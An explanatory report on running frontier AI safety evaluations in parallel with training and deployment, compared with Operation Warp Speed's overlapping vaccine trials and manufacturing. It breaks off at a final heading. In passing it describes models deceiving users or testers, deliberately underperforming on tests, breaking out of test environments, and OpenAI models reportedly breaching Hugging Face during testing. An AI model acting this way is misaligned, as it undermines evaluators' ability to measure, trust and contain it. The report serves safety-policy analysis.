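# Running safety evaluation in parallel with scale-up for frontier AI systems

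## What does it mean to test an AI system while scaling it up?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on large clusters of chips and then release them to customers, who use them to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or plan a biological weapon, and a model can also cause harm without being asked to. Developers and outside testers therefore run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the company releases it. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm, such as a misuse filter, a usage limit or monitoring.

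Testing an AI system while scaling it up means starting some stages of the work before the stages that would normally precede them have finished. If the stages ran one after another, the company would finish the model, testers would examine it, and only after they had reported would the company give people access and build the data centres to serve them. Governments and vaccine makers overlapped stages in 2020, most famously in the American programme Operation Warp Speed. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on which of a frontier model's many stages overlap.

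### The life of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing a model, from collecting data to updating the model after release, and notes that they often overlap in practice. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the model gradually learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that the developer has not yet shaped for use. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the named model comes after a long series of experiments, and that companies also train models they never release.

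Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. Throughout training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while training continues. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and web browsing tools, so that it can work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps.

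The developer's own staff are the first to make serious use of the resulting model. During this internal deployment, the model may have access to the company's private code, training systems and safety tests. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months, and that it lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. They add that some insiders may work with versions that lack the public model's safety filters. The developer may then release the model to trusted partners, who usually want it to strengthen their defences, and later to the general public.

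Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of these stages in early 2026. In its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, Anthropic reports testing several snapshots during training. Early signs suggested the model was unusually capable, so the company withheld the first usable version from most of its staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It opened the model to staff on 24 February. On 7 April, it announced that a small number of partners could use the model, only for defensive cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It did not plan a general release.

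A successor came out in June in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that both have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but that Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A single model can therefore be at two stages of release at once. Risk assessment also continues after general release. By the time Anthropic issued the 5.1 versions, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

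### What scales up

Scale-up can mean growth in the computing power used to train a model, the number of people and systems with access to it, or the infrastructure that serves them. These tend to grow together, but the risk of testing late is different for each.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If testers examine a checkpoint while training continues, the model has trained beyond that checkpoint by the time they report. No customers are using the model yet, so the risk falls on the developer and on whatever its computers can reach. This risk is larger than it used to look. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had breached another AI company, Hugging Face, during safety testing. It also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation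 Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the quality of its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

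Widening access raises a separate issue, because each new group of users brings purposes, skills and computer systems that the testers did not try. If the tests are still running, these users and the people around them are exposed to any problems the tests have not yet found. How serious this is depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. The framework that Meta follows distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download, even if a test finds a problem after release.

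The risk of building infrastructure before safety tests are finished is mostly financial. A developer that orders chips and buildings before it knows whether the product will pass is making an at-risk investment. Yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. A half-built data centre cannot help anyone make a weapon, but building early does create indirect risks. Idle capacity costs money every day, which puts pressure on whoever must judge a doubtful test result, and chips bought to serve customers can also be used to train a larger model.

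### What the testers do

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They use question sets and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Behaviour and alignment tests check what a model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives its users or takes destructive shortcuts when a task gets hard. In safeguard red teaming, specialists try to get past a model's filters and refusals. Human uplift studies test whether a model makes people better at a harmless stand-in for a harmful task, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

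All of this depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best so that tests don't understate its capabilities. It also depends on testing the right version of the model. For its June models, Anthropic measured underlying capabilities on Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, and used Fable 5 when it wanted to know what the public would encounter. Capability testing can therefore begin before any safeguards exist, though attempts to break a safeguard have to wait until it is built.

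Safety tests take very different amounts of time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a pilot scheme with three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks, while full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so the slowest and most thorough tests start last and are the first to lose time when the release date is fixed.

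Testing during training is already company policy, at least on paper. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that these typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Nine of the twelve also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protections.

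### One model, two schedules

Suppose a developer is making a model named Heron. Every duration below is illustrative, though a few have real counterparts. For example, outside testers get 28 days, which equals the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In practice, real testers often get less. Days count from the start of pretraining.

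| Stage | Length (days) | Queue | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90 | 0–90 | 0–90 |
| Post-training | 45 | 90–135 | 90–135 |
| Developer's own capability and behaviour tests | 20 | 135–155 | checkpoints from day 60; finished model 135–142 |
| Outside evaluation | 28 | 155–183 | 121–149 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 21 | 183–204 | 121–142 |
| Internal deployment before partners join | 30 | 204–234 | 112–142 |
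| Partner access before general release | 45 | 234–279 | 142–187 |
| Building capacity to serve the public | 60 | 279–339 | 90–150 |
| General release | | day 339 | day 187 |

Overlapping the stages brings general release forward by 152 days. Building early saves 60 days, taking internal deployment out of the sequence saves 30, and running the outside evaluation alongside other stages saves 28. Attacking the safeguards while other work goes on saves another 21. Testing checkpoints saves the last 13, which leaves only a week of the developer's own tests for the finished model.

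Running the tests in parallel means the developer makes decisions with less evidence than it would have in the queue. On day 90 it commits money to serving capacity after only a month of checkpoint tests, whereas in the queue it would have had every test result and the partners' experience as well. On day 112 its staff start using an unfinished version after a one-day check; in the queue they would have waited for 69 days of tests on the finished model. Partners get access on day 142, a week before the outside testers report. All the tests have ended by day 187, but the outside testers spent 14 of their 28 days on versions that the developer later changed, and the people attacking the safeguards spent 14 of their 21 days on such versions.

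It is hard to know in advance how much the ageing matters. When American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the version they tested had trouble using tools. The testers adapted their set-up, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* cautioned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests.

Taking more risk does not always save more time. If the developer makes partners wait for the outside testers' report, release slips only from day 187 to day 194, so letting partners in early saves seven days out of 152. Early internal use may save no time at all. If staff and partners both started on day 142, the release date would not change, but it would slip to day 217 if staff had to complete their 30 days before partners could start.

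Internal use is also a kind of test. Anthropic says that the 24-hour check missed the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, which was discovered only when staff used the model under monitoring, and that it changed the training at several points in response. A developer that keeps its staff from using Heron until day 142 avoids the risks of internal use but also forgoes the evidence it would have produced.

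Counting the days an overlap saves is easier than judging whether it exposes anyone to untested risk. Early building mostly saves time without doing so, while early partner access saves time by exposing people to that risk. Outsiders are poorly placed to tell which kind of overlap a developer is using. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, while internal deployment of an AI model generates no comparable signal. Independent testers have mostly worked through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). California and New York now require developers to report periodically on the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues find that the laws give companies wide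 discretion over what the reports contain.

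## How did COVID-19 vaccine programmes overlap their stages?

A vaccine normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and more than 65% of candidates fail, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech received US emergency authorization for their vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published on 10 January. They and their competitors started many stages early, most of them with public money. Regulators published much of the trial data, so outsiders can check which overlaps put people at risk and which risked only money.

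### The usual order

Researchers pick a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus, and design a candidate vaccine that prompts the immune system to recognise it. They test the candidate in cells and animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials usually enrol fewer than 100 healthy volunteers to check for side effects as the dose rises. Phase 2 trials enrol a few dozen to several hundred people, and phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease. The company then applies for a licence, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and the factories.

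Companies keep to this order partly to save money. *Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021) reports that two companies said each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and that each result helps them judge whether the next phase will succeed. Working in this order also involves long waits. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but in 2020 the review took three weeks.

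Earlier, unhurried research also helped speed up vaccine development in 2020. Scientists had been developing treatments based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, since the late 1980s. They had also spent a decade studying coronaviruses, with public funding.

### What Operation Warp Speed changed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between its health and defence departments to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Accounts of the cost differ. GAO counted about $13 billion committed by the end of 2020. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, gives $18 billion as the usual figure, but reports that some officials said or wrote that it was $26–30 billion. The paper also cites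 an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, which would make even the highest figure little more than one day's losses.

The programme backed six vaccine candidates of three types. mRNA vaccines deliver the instructions for the coronavirus's spike protein inside a droplet of fat. Viral-vector vaccines carry those instructions in a different virus that cannot reproduce, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself.

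| Company | Type | People in main US-led trial | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 43,548 | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | about 30,400 | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | about 44,000 | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | viral vector | about 32,000 | none |
| Novavax | protein | about 30,000 | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | protein | not begun by January 2021 | none |

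Funding several candidates at once was a hedge against failure, and D'Souza and colleagues calculate the odds. From a list of 20 candidates, they take the four that looked most promising, each with an estimated 28.8% chance of success. If the four succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of the four used the same method, inactivated virus, and might all fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance to 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA candidate raises it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA candidate's own chance is only 21.6%. The government could have saved money by trying candidates one after another, but even at an optimistic one year each, the fourth would not have arrived until the fourth year.

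Companies also overlapped their trial phases. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing its phase 1 trial, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in a single trial. At least half of the six companies began testing in people before finishing certain animal studies. They relied on data from earlier vaccines built with the same technology, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, credits faster FDA review for cutting the gap between phases 2 and 3 from six months to three weeks. GAO instead attributes the cut to company staff reading the data faster.

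The most expensive overlap was at-risk manufacturing, which means equipping factories and making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Five of the six companies had started making doses on a commercial scale by January 2021. The government reduced their risk with advance purchase contracts, most of which committed it to buying doses even if the FDA never authorised them, according to the Institute for Progress. Taxpayers carried most of the manufacturing risk for Moderna. Pfizer, a much larger company, carried its own, because it took no development money from the programme and its July 2020 contract, worth about $2 billion for 100 million doses, paid out only if the vaccine succeeded.

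Early manufacturing allowed vaccination to begin on 14 December, three days after the first authorisation, but it did not end the shortage. By 31 January the two authorised companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

Regulators also overlapped their work with the trials. In a rolling review, a regulator reads each batch of data as the company produces it, instead of waiting for a complete application. The European Medicines Agency began reading Pfizer and BioNTech's laboratory data on 6 October 2020, received the formal application on 1 December and recommended the vaccine on 21 December. Its standard review can take up to 210 days. In the United States, companies had to describe their manufacturing process at least a month before they applied,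 according to the advice in FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers. Rolling review need not lower the standard of evidence, but the regulator's staff may spend weeks on a vaccine that later fails.

### The two mRNA trials

Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna both started their large trials on 27 July 2020, with similar designs. A computer randomly assigned each volunteer to two injections of either the vaccine or salt water, and the staff who assessed the volunteers did not know which they had received. The companies then counted the volunteers who fell ill with COVID-19 in their daily lives. The timing of the analyses depended on the number of cases, so the trials went faster when the virus was spreading quickly.

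*Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies, reports that Pfizer and BioNTech raised their enrolment target from 30,000 to 44,000 people during the trial. By 14 November they had randomised 43,548 people at 152 sites, most of them in the United States. The companies had planned a first analysis after 32 cases but dropped that plan after talks with the FDA. The first analysis instead covered 94 cases, and on 9 November the companies announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The final analysis covered 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two groups' illness rates. The groups were almost the same size, so 1 − 8/162 gives the published figure of 95%.

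Moderna's trial randomised about 30,400 people. FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that the interim analysis, which used data up to 7 November, had 5 cases in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 94.5%. The final analysis, two weeks later, had 11 and 185 cases, respectively, for an efficacy of 94.1%. The number of cases doubled between the two analyses because infections were surging across the country. The same trial would have needed much longer to reach the same result in a period with fewer infections.

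By then the FDA also wanted safety data from a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, so at least half of participants had to be observed for that long. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), both of the FDA's vaccine office, explained that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, and that two months would also give an early sign if protection was fading quickly. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full licence. Krause and Gruber conceded that there was a case for waiting longer, because some candidates used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used before.

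The agency also asked for an efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. It wanted about five severe cases in the placebo group so that it could check whether vaccinated people got sicker than others when they caught the virus.

The two-month rule made an authorization before the November presidential election unlikely, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) says that there were reports that the White House had blocked the guidance, and that the FDA published it on 6 October, hours after disclosing some of the same advice in its briefing papers. Two officials told KUNC that nobody had blocked it.

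The follow-up rule seems to have caused little delay, although without it a company might have applied in October with fewer cases. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, 11 days after announcing its first result. Moderna applied on 30 November, when its median follow-up was only seven weeks, and sent nine-week data on 7 December, while the FDA was already reviewing the first batch. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. A drawback of this overlap was that the FDA, as it acknowledged, verified the later data less thoroughly than the earlier data and relied partly on the two sets agreeing with each other.

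### Who carried the risk

D'Souza and colleagues write that working in parallel "incurred financial risk" but sped up development "without compromising safety". This is right for the factories and purchase contracts, because if a vaccine had failed its trial, the company would have thrown the doses away and nobody outside the trial would have received one. Mass vaccination still waited for phase 3 results, and all six companies collected safety and antibody data from a small group before moving on to thousands of people.

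It also helped that different people spent the money and judged the results. Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, insisted on a clear separation between his agency and Operation Warp Speed. The programme's rules partly reflected this by requiring other government agencies, but not the FDA, to inform a coordinating team before they contacted a manufacturer.

The overlaps in the trials were different because they put some risk on volunteers. People in phase 1 received vaccines that had not been through all the usual animal studies, and people in phase 3 joined before researchers had finished following the phase 1 group. These volunteers had agreed to take part in an experiment, and the trials had safeguards. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, an independent board reviewed the safety data, and a stopping rule addressed the risk that the vaccine might make the disease worse. The rule would take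 effect if the vaccine group had so large a share of the severe cases that chance alone would produce such a split no more than 5% of the time. The trial never met this condition.

The public also bore a little of the risk. One company told GAO that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed because it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose. Trial participants had typically been followed for two months, instead of six, before the public received the vaccines. Recipients also included people whom the first large trials had generally excluded, such as pregnant women and people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, though GAO notes that such exclusions are not unusual in an ordinary programme.

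### What the trials were too small to see

With about 19,000 people in each group, the Pfizer–BioNTech trial had more than an 83% chance of detecting at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. It was likely to detect no cases of much rarer side effects. Three such side effects were identified after authorization.

The first was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The FDA briefing on Moderna's trial reported no case soon after vaccination. Within weeks of the roll-out, doctors had reported more than 20 suspected cases in the United States. The rates were 11.1 per million doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At the higher rate, the roughly 43,000 vaccine doses in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial would produce about half a case. Most reactions began within 15 minutes, so vaccination sites could watch people for a short time and treat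 them on the spot. The FDA put a warning in the fact sheets for recipients.

These reports came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and patients. A report does not prove that the vaccine caused the illness, and many cases are never reported. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore also searches the medical records of several large health-care organisations to compare how often an illness occurs with and without a recent vaccination.

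The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause after six reports among 6.8 million doses, all in women under 50. The agencies were already alert to the problem because European countries had seen similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology. The pause gave them time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. By the time the agencies lifted the pause ten days later, they had found 15 cases in about 8 million doses, or roughly 2 per million overall and 7 per million among women aged 18 to 49. By March 2022 the total had reached 60 cases and nine deaths, about 3.2 cases per million doses,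 and in May the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

The company's trial had contained a warning. In October 2020 Johnson & Johnson halted dosing for 11 days after a participant fell ill. He was later revealed to be a 25-year-old man in the vaccine group with a clot in the brain. Investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was to blame, and the trial resumed. At 3.2 cases per million, only about one in 14 trials with a vaccine group of 22,000 would be expected to include a case, and investigators could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine or chance had caused it.

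Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to find. It mainly affected young men in the days after a second dose of an mRNA vaccine, and most countries had vaccinated old people first. Israel's health ministry was investigating cases by April 2021. By mid-June, Americans had received nearly 300 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines. The CDC's advisers reviewed the American evidence on 23 June, and the FDA added a warning two days later, more than six months after the first authorization. The CDC put the reported rate at about 63 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 17 and about 4 per million among females aged 12 to 29. Even at the higher rate, about one in 16,000, the Pfizer–BioNTech trial was unlikely to detect the condition, because half its participants were over 52 and only a small share were young men.

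The CDC continued to recommend the vaccines for young men. It estimated that every million second doses among males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions for COVID-19 over about four months, with 39 to 47 expected cases of myocarditis. The balance was less favourable for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because Americans had two alternatives by then. Having these alternatives was a benefit of backing several candidates, largely separate from the original aim of reducing the risk that all of them would fail.

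A slower programme would probably not have caught these problems. The clots usually appeared within about two weeks and the myocarditis within days, so six months of follow-up on the same volunteers would have added very little. Detecting them took far more people and, for myocarditis, more people in the affected age group. The fast roll-out did increase the number of people who had received a vaccine by the time the warning came. It also brought the benefits forward. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme's vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States in their first ten months.

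Vaccinating old people first made sense because they were the most likely to die of COVID-19, but it meant that months of reassuring data provided little evidence about safety in teenage boys. Releasing any product to one group at a time can cause the same problem if the early groups differ from the later ones in ways that affect safety.

### What other programmes could reuse

The Institute for Progress identifies four features that could work elsewhere: a clear goal, a government willing to take on investment risk, close coordination between agencies, and faster regulatory procedures. It considers parallel manufacturing specific to the pandemic. That approach may apply more widely, since it was one of the few changes that saved time without exposing anyone to an untested product. But it only makes sense where a delay would do more harm than wasting the stock. D'Souza and colleagues similarly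 argue that less urgent problems are better tackled in sequence, so that lessons from earlier projects can inform later ones.

A vaccine maker that finished a year early could expect much the same price for its product, even though the public would benefit enormously. The government therefore had to pay for speed, which it did through purchase contracts. D'Souza and colleagues would reserve this kind of programme for cases where the market offers too little reward. AI developers hardly fit that description, since they are already using private money to build data centres before they have their test results. An AI version of Operation Warp Speed would have more reason to spend public money on testing than on scale-up.

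Both studies also count a concrete goal among the conditions for success, although D'Souza and colleagues suggest that the huge budget was perhaps the key feature, because most of the others depended on it. Operation Warp Speed's goal was at least one safe and effective vaccine, in large quantities, by a fixed date. Its leaders worked with the FDA and the companies to agree on what the phase 3 trials should measure, and every company knew the FDA's 50% efficacy threshold in advance. The Institute for Progress warns that the model helps little when the product is "underspecified" or still needs a major scientific advance.

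D'Souza and colleagues make the same point with two American programmes from the 1940s. A wartime commission produced the country's first licensed flu vaccine in under two years, because scientists had spent the previous decade learning how to isolate and grow the virus. Crash programmes for anthrax and other less familiar diseases failed, because nobody understood the underlying science well enough. AI testers can already measure some dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer, but they are much less able to specify a test that would show a model is safe in general. By this argument, running more tests in parallel would not by itself solve that problem.

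## Which testing can start before the model is finished?

Testers can do much of their work before the model exists. They can decide which harms to look for, write the test tasks, build secure computers to run them on and recruit people for studies. Some tests can run on an unfinished model, and a few have to wait for the version that customers will get. The table sorts the main items by when each first becomes useful.

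| Work | Earliest useful point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Before training | They depend on how attacks and accidents happen, which experts can study without the model |
| Test suites and secure test environments | Before training | Testers can debug them on existing models |
| Plans and recruitment for human studies | Before training | Only the study sessions themselves need the model |
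| Forecasts from smaller models | Before training | Small models are quick and cheap to train |
| Automated capability tests | Checkpoints | They are cheap enough to repeat throughout training |
| Expert-led capability tests | Late checkpoints, then the finished model | They cost too much to repeat often, and late changes can add abilities |
| Behaviour and alignment tests | Checkpoints from post-training, then the finished model | Post-training shapes how the model behaves |
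| Attacks on safeguards | Prototypes on an older model, then the finished product | A filter may work differently with a new model behind it |

### Before training starts

Testers can write tests based on a threat model before the new AI model is finished. A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, what steps they would take and which steps they could not manage without help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, calls the steps that need help bottlenecks. If biologists think most would-be attackers would fail at the laboratory work, testers can write a test of whether a model can coach a novice through it. Writing that test takes time and biologists' help. The experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, though, and a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in some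 other way.

Testers can also build their tasks and test computers early, using models already on sale to find faults. The computers need particular care because models have broken out of test environments. Early preparation can also free up much of a short testing window. Suppose the outside testers of Heron, the imaginary model in the earlier schedule, would otherwise spend 9 of their 28 days connecting to the model, repairing broken tasks and agreeing on terms. If they did all this beforehand, they would have 28 days of testing instead of 19 without delaying the release.

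Researchers can arrange ethical approval, participants, a suitable laboratory and an analysis plan for a human uplift study before the model is finished. Writing the analysis plan in advance also makes it harder to pick whichever measure gives a convenient answer. Researchers could even run the comparison group early, since its members work without the new model. But the two groups would then work months apart, and anything else that changed in between, such as better search tools, would make the comparison less reliable. Because these studies are so expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically, rather than for every release, and applying the results to similar models.

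Forecasts from smaller models are the least reliable item in this group. A developer trains several small models with increasing amounts of computing power, plots their results and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. This works fairly well for the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text and tends to fall smoothly. It works less well for dangerous abilities, partly because these often require many steps in a row, so steady improvement on each step can make the whole ability seem to appear suddenly. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time.

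Some developers have therefore started to give partial credit in their tests, or to break a hard task into component skills, so that they can see progress before the first complete success. This helps with scoring, but the larger problem is that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given gain on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) will translate into real-world ability, as the Forum acknowledges in its report. Developers can still use forecasts to decide which planned model needs the most testing, but forecasts are too weak to replace any of the tests.

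### Testing a checkpoint

A large developer has many training runs going at once and must decide which to watch. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies skip dangerous-capability tests for models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model is specialised in something risky, such as biological sequences. Staff also look at whether the run uses a major new method and whether the company plans to sell the resulting model as its flagship.

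During selected training runs, staff put saved copies of the model through automated tests that need little compute and compare the scores with those of earlier generations at the same stage. If the scores depart sharply from the earlier pattern, staff run a deeper test. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt one, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

The type of hazard affects how early the deeper test should happen. An unskilled criminal can misuse a model only once it is widely available, so a developer can leave tests for that kind of misuse until nearer the release. Tests of whether a model acts on its own or deceives its testers need to happen earlier, since either behavior could cause trouble inside the company. Tests for abilities that a foreign intelligence service would want also need to happen earlier, because a spy could steal the weights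 during training.

The published policies vary in how firmly they commit to these ideas. METR, a testing organisation, compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found that nine specified when or how often the company would run evaluations. OpenAI's policy at that time defined two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. Requiring safeguards during development only works if somebody tests checkpoints.

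Anthropic's current policy relies more on judgement. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. If the company determines that a model in internal use could pose risks of sabotage or automated AI research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The sections on reports and governance set no fixed interval for tests during training. They also let the company decide when a risk is "significantly" greater. The 30 days run from that decision, and staff may already have been using the model for some time by then.

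Once a trigger has led to a deeper test, the testers have to draw out the model's abilities. A copy straight from pretraining often follows instructions poorly, so it may need brief extra training first. Testers also want a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal looks much like an inability. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos Preview for some of its tests. Testers then supply tools, improve their instructions and allow several attempts.

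It is hard to say how much elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, is enough. A reasonable aim is to match the effort a capable attacker could make before the next test, and a practical sign of success is that further effort no longer raises the score. Both take considerable work to establish. Seven of the twelve policies METR compared included a commitment to elicit a model's full abilities. Two of the companies that had promised tests on a timetable had made no such commitment.

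A timetable can interfere with thorough testing. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review from October 2024, when its rules called for tests every three months. The latest round had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

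### How large a margin?

The less often a developer tests, the more the model improves between tests. The developer can allow for this by setting an alarm threshold below the level it considers dangerous, with a margin that covers all the growth until the next result. If capability-relevant resources grow by a factor of *g* each year and the next result will arrive in *t* years, the margin must be at least a factor of *g* raised to the power *t*.

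Developers often measure this growth in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, tests that take a month to complete need a margin of about 2.1 if they are run every three months, and about 3.6 if they are run every six.

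Anthropic's earlier policy had a sixfold margin in computing power, which would have been ample for either interval. But the 2024 review found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. The company could not confidently predict how far a model was from the danger level, so its staff relied on experience and rough estimates. A margin measured in computing power offers little protection if nobody knows how much ability the extra computing power will bring. Anthropic considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

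The February 2026 version of the policy was a complete rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, argued that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That is a fair defence, but outsiders who could check whether a company had tested on time under a three-month rule can hardly do so under a rule that depends on the company's own judgement.

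Growth in computing power within a single training run may be a smaller problem than the changes that come after pretraining. If Heron's pretraining proceeds at an even pace, the day-90 model has received only 1.5 times as much computing power as the day-60 checkpoint.

### Why a clean result may not last

Post-training can teach a model to use tools, check its own work and continue with a task for hours. A checkpoint tested before post-training may have most of the knowledge needed for a cyberattack but lose track of the task after a few steps. If post-training fixes that, an earlier finding that the model could not complete the attack no longer applies.

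New tools can have the same effect without any further training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that lacks a dangerous ability with today's tools might gain it with tools released later. It also notes that testers usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could take ideas from one model and have another carry them out.

Extra computation when the model is in use can also raise its chance of success. If a model breaks into a computer on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked, as is usually possible in hacking, needs only one success. Testers who allow a single attempt may therefore judge the model weak at a task that a customer with a larger budget could use it to complete within a day.

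If a training checkpoint can do something dangerous, the finished model probably can too, and the developer has gained weeks to prepare safeguards. If the checkpoint cannot, the developer has learned little about the finished model's capabilities. Results from behavioural tests, good or bad, may not hold for the finished model, because post-training can remove bad behaviour or introduce it.

Anthropic bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend across earlier checkpoints. A steep rise suggests that further gains are coming, but the company describes trends as very noisy and backward-looking. It had to rely on them for Mythos Preview because the model got nearly everything right on many of its most objective tests. Late in the process, Anthropic also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A schedule that moves most of the testing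 to checkpoints needs to leave enough time at the end to find such mistakes.

### What has to wait

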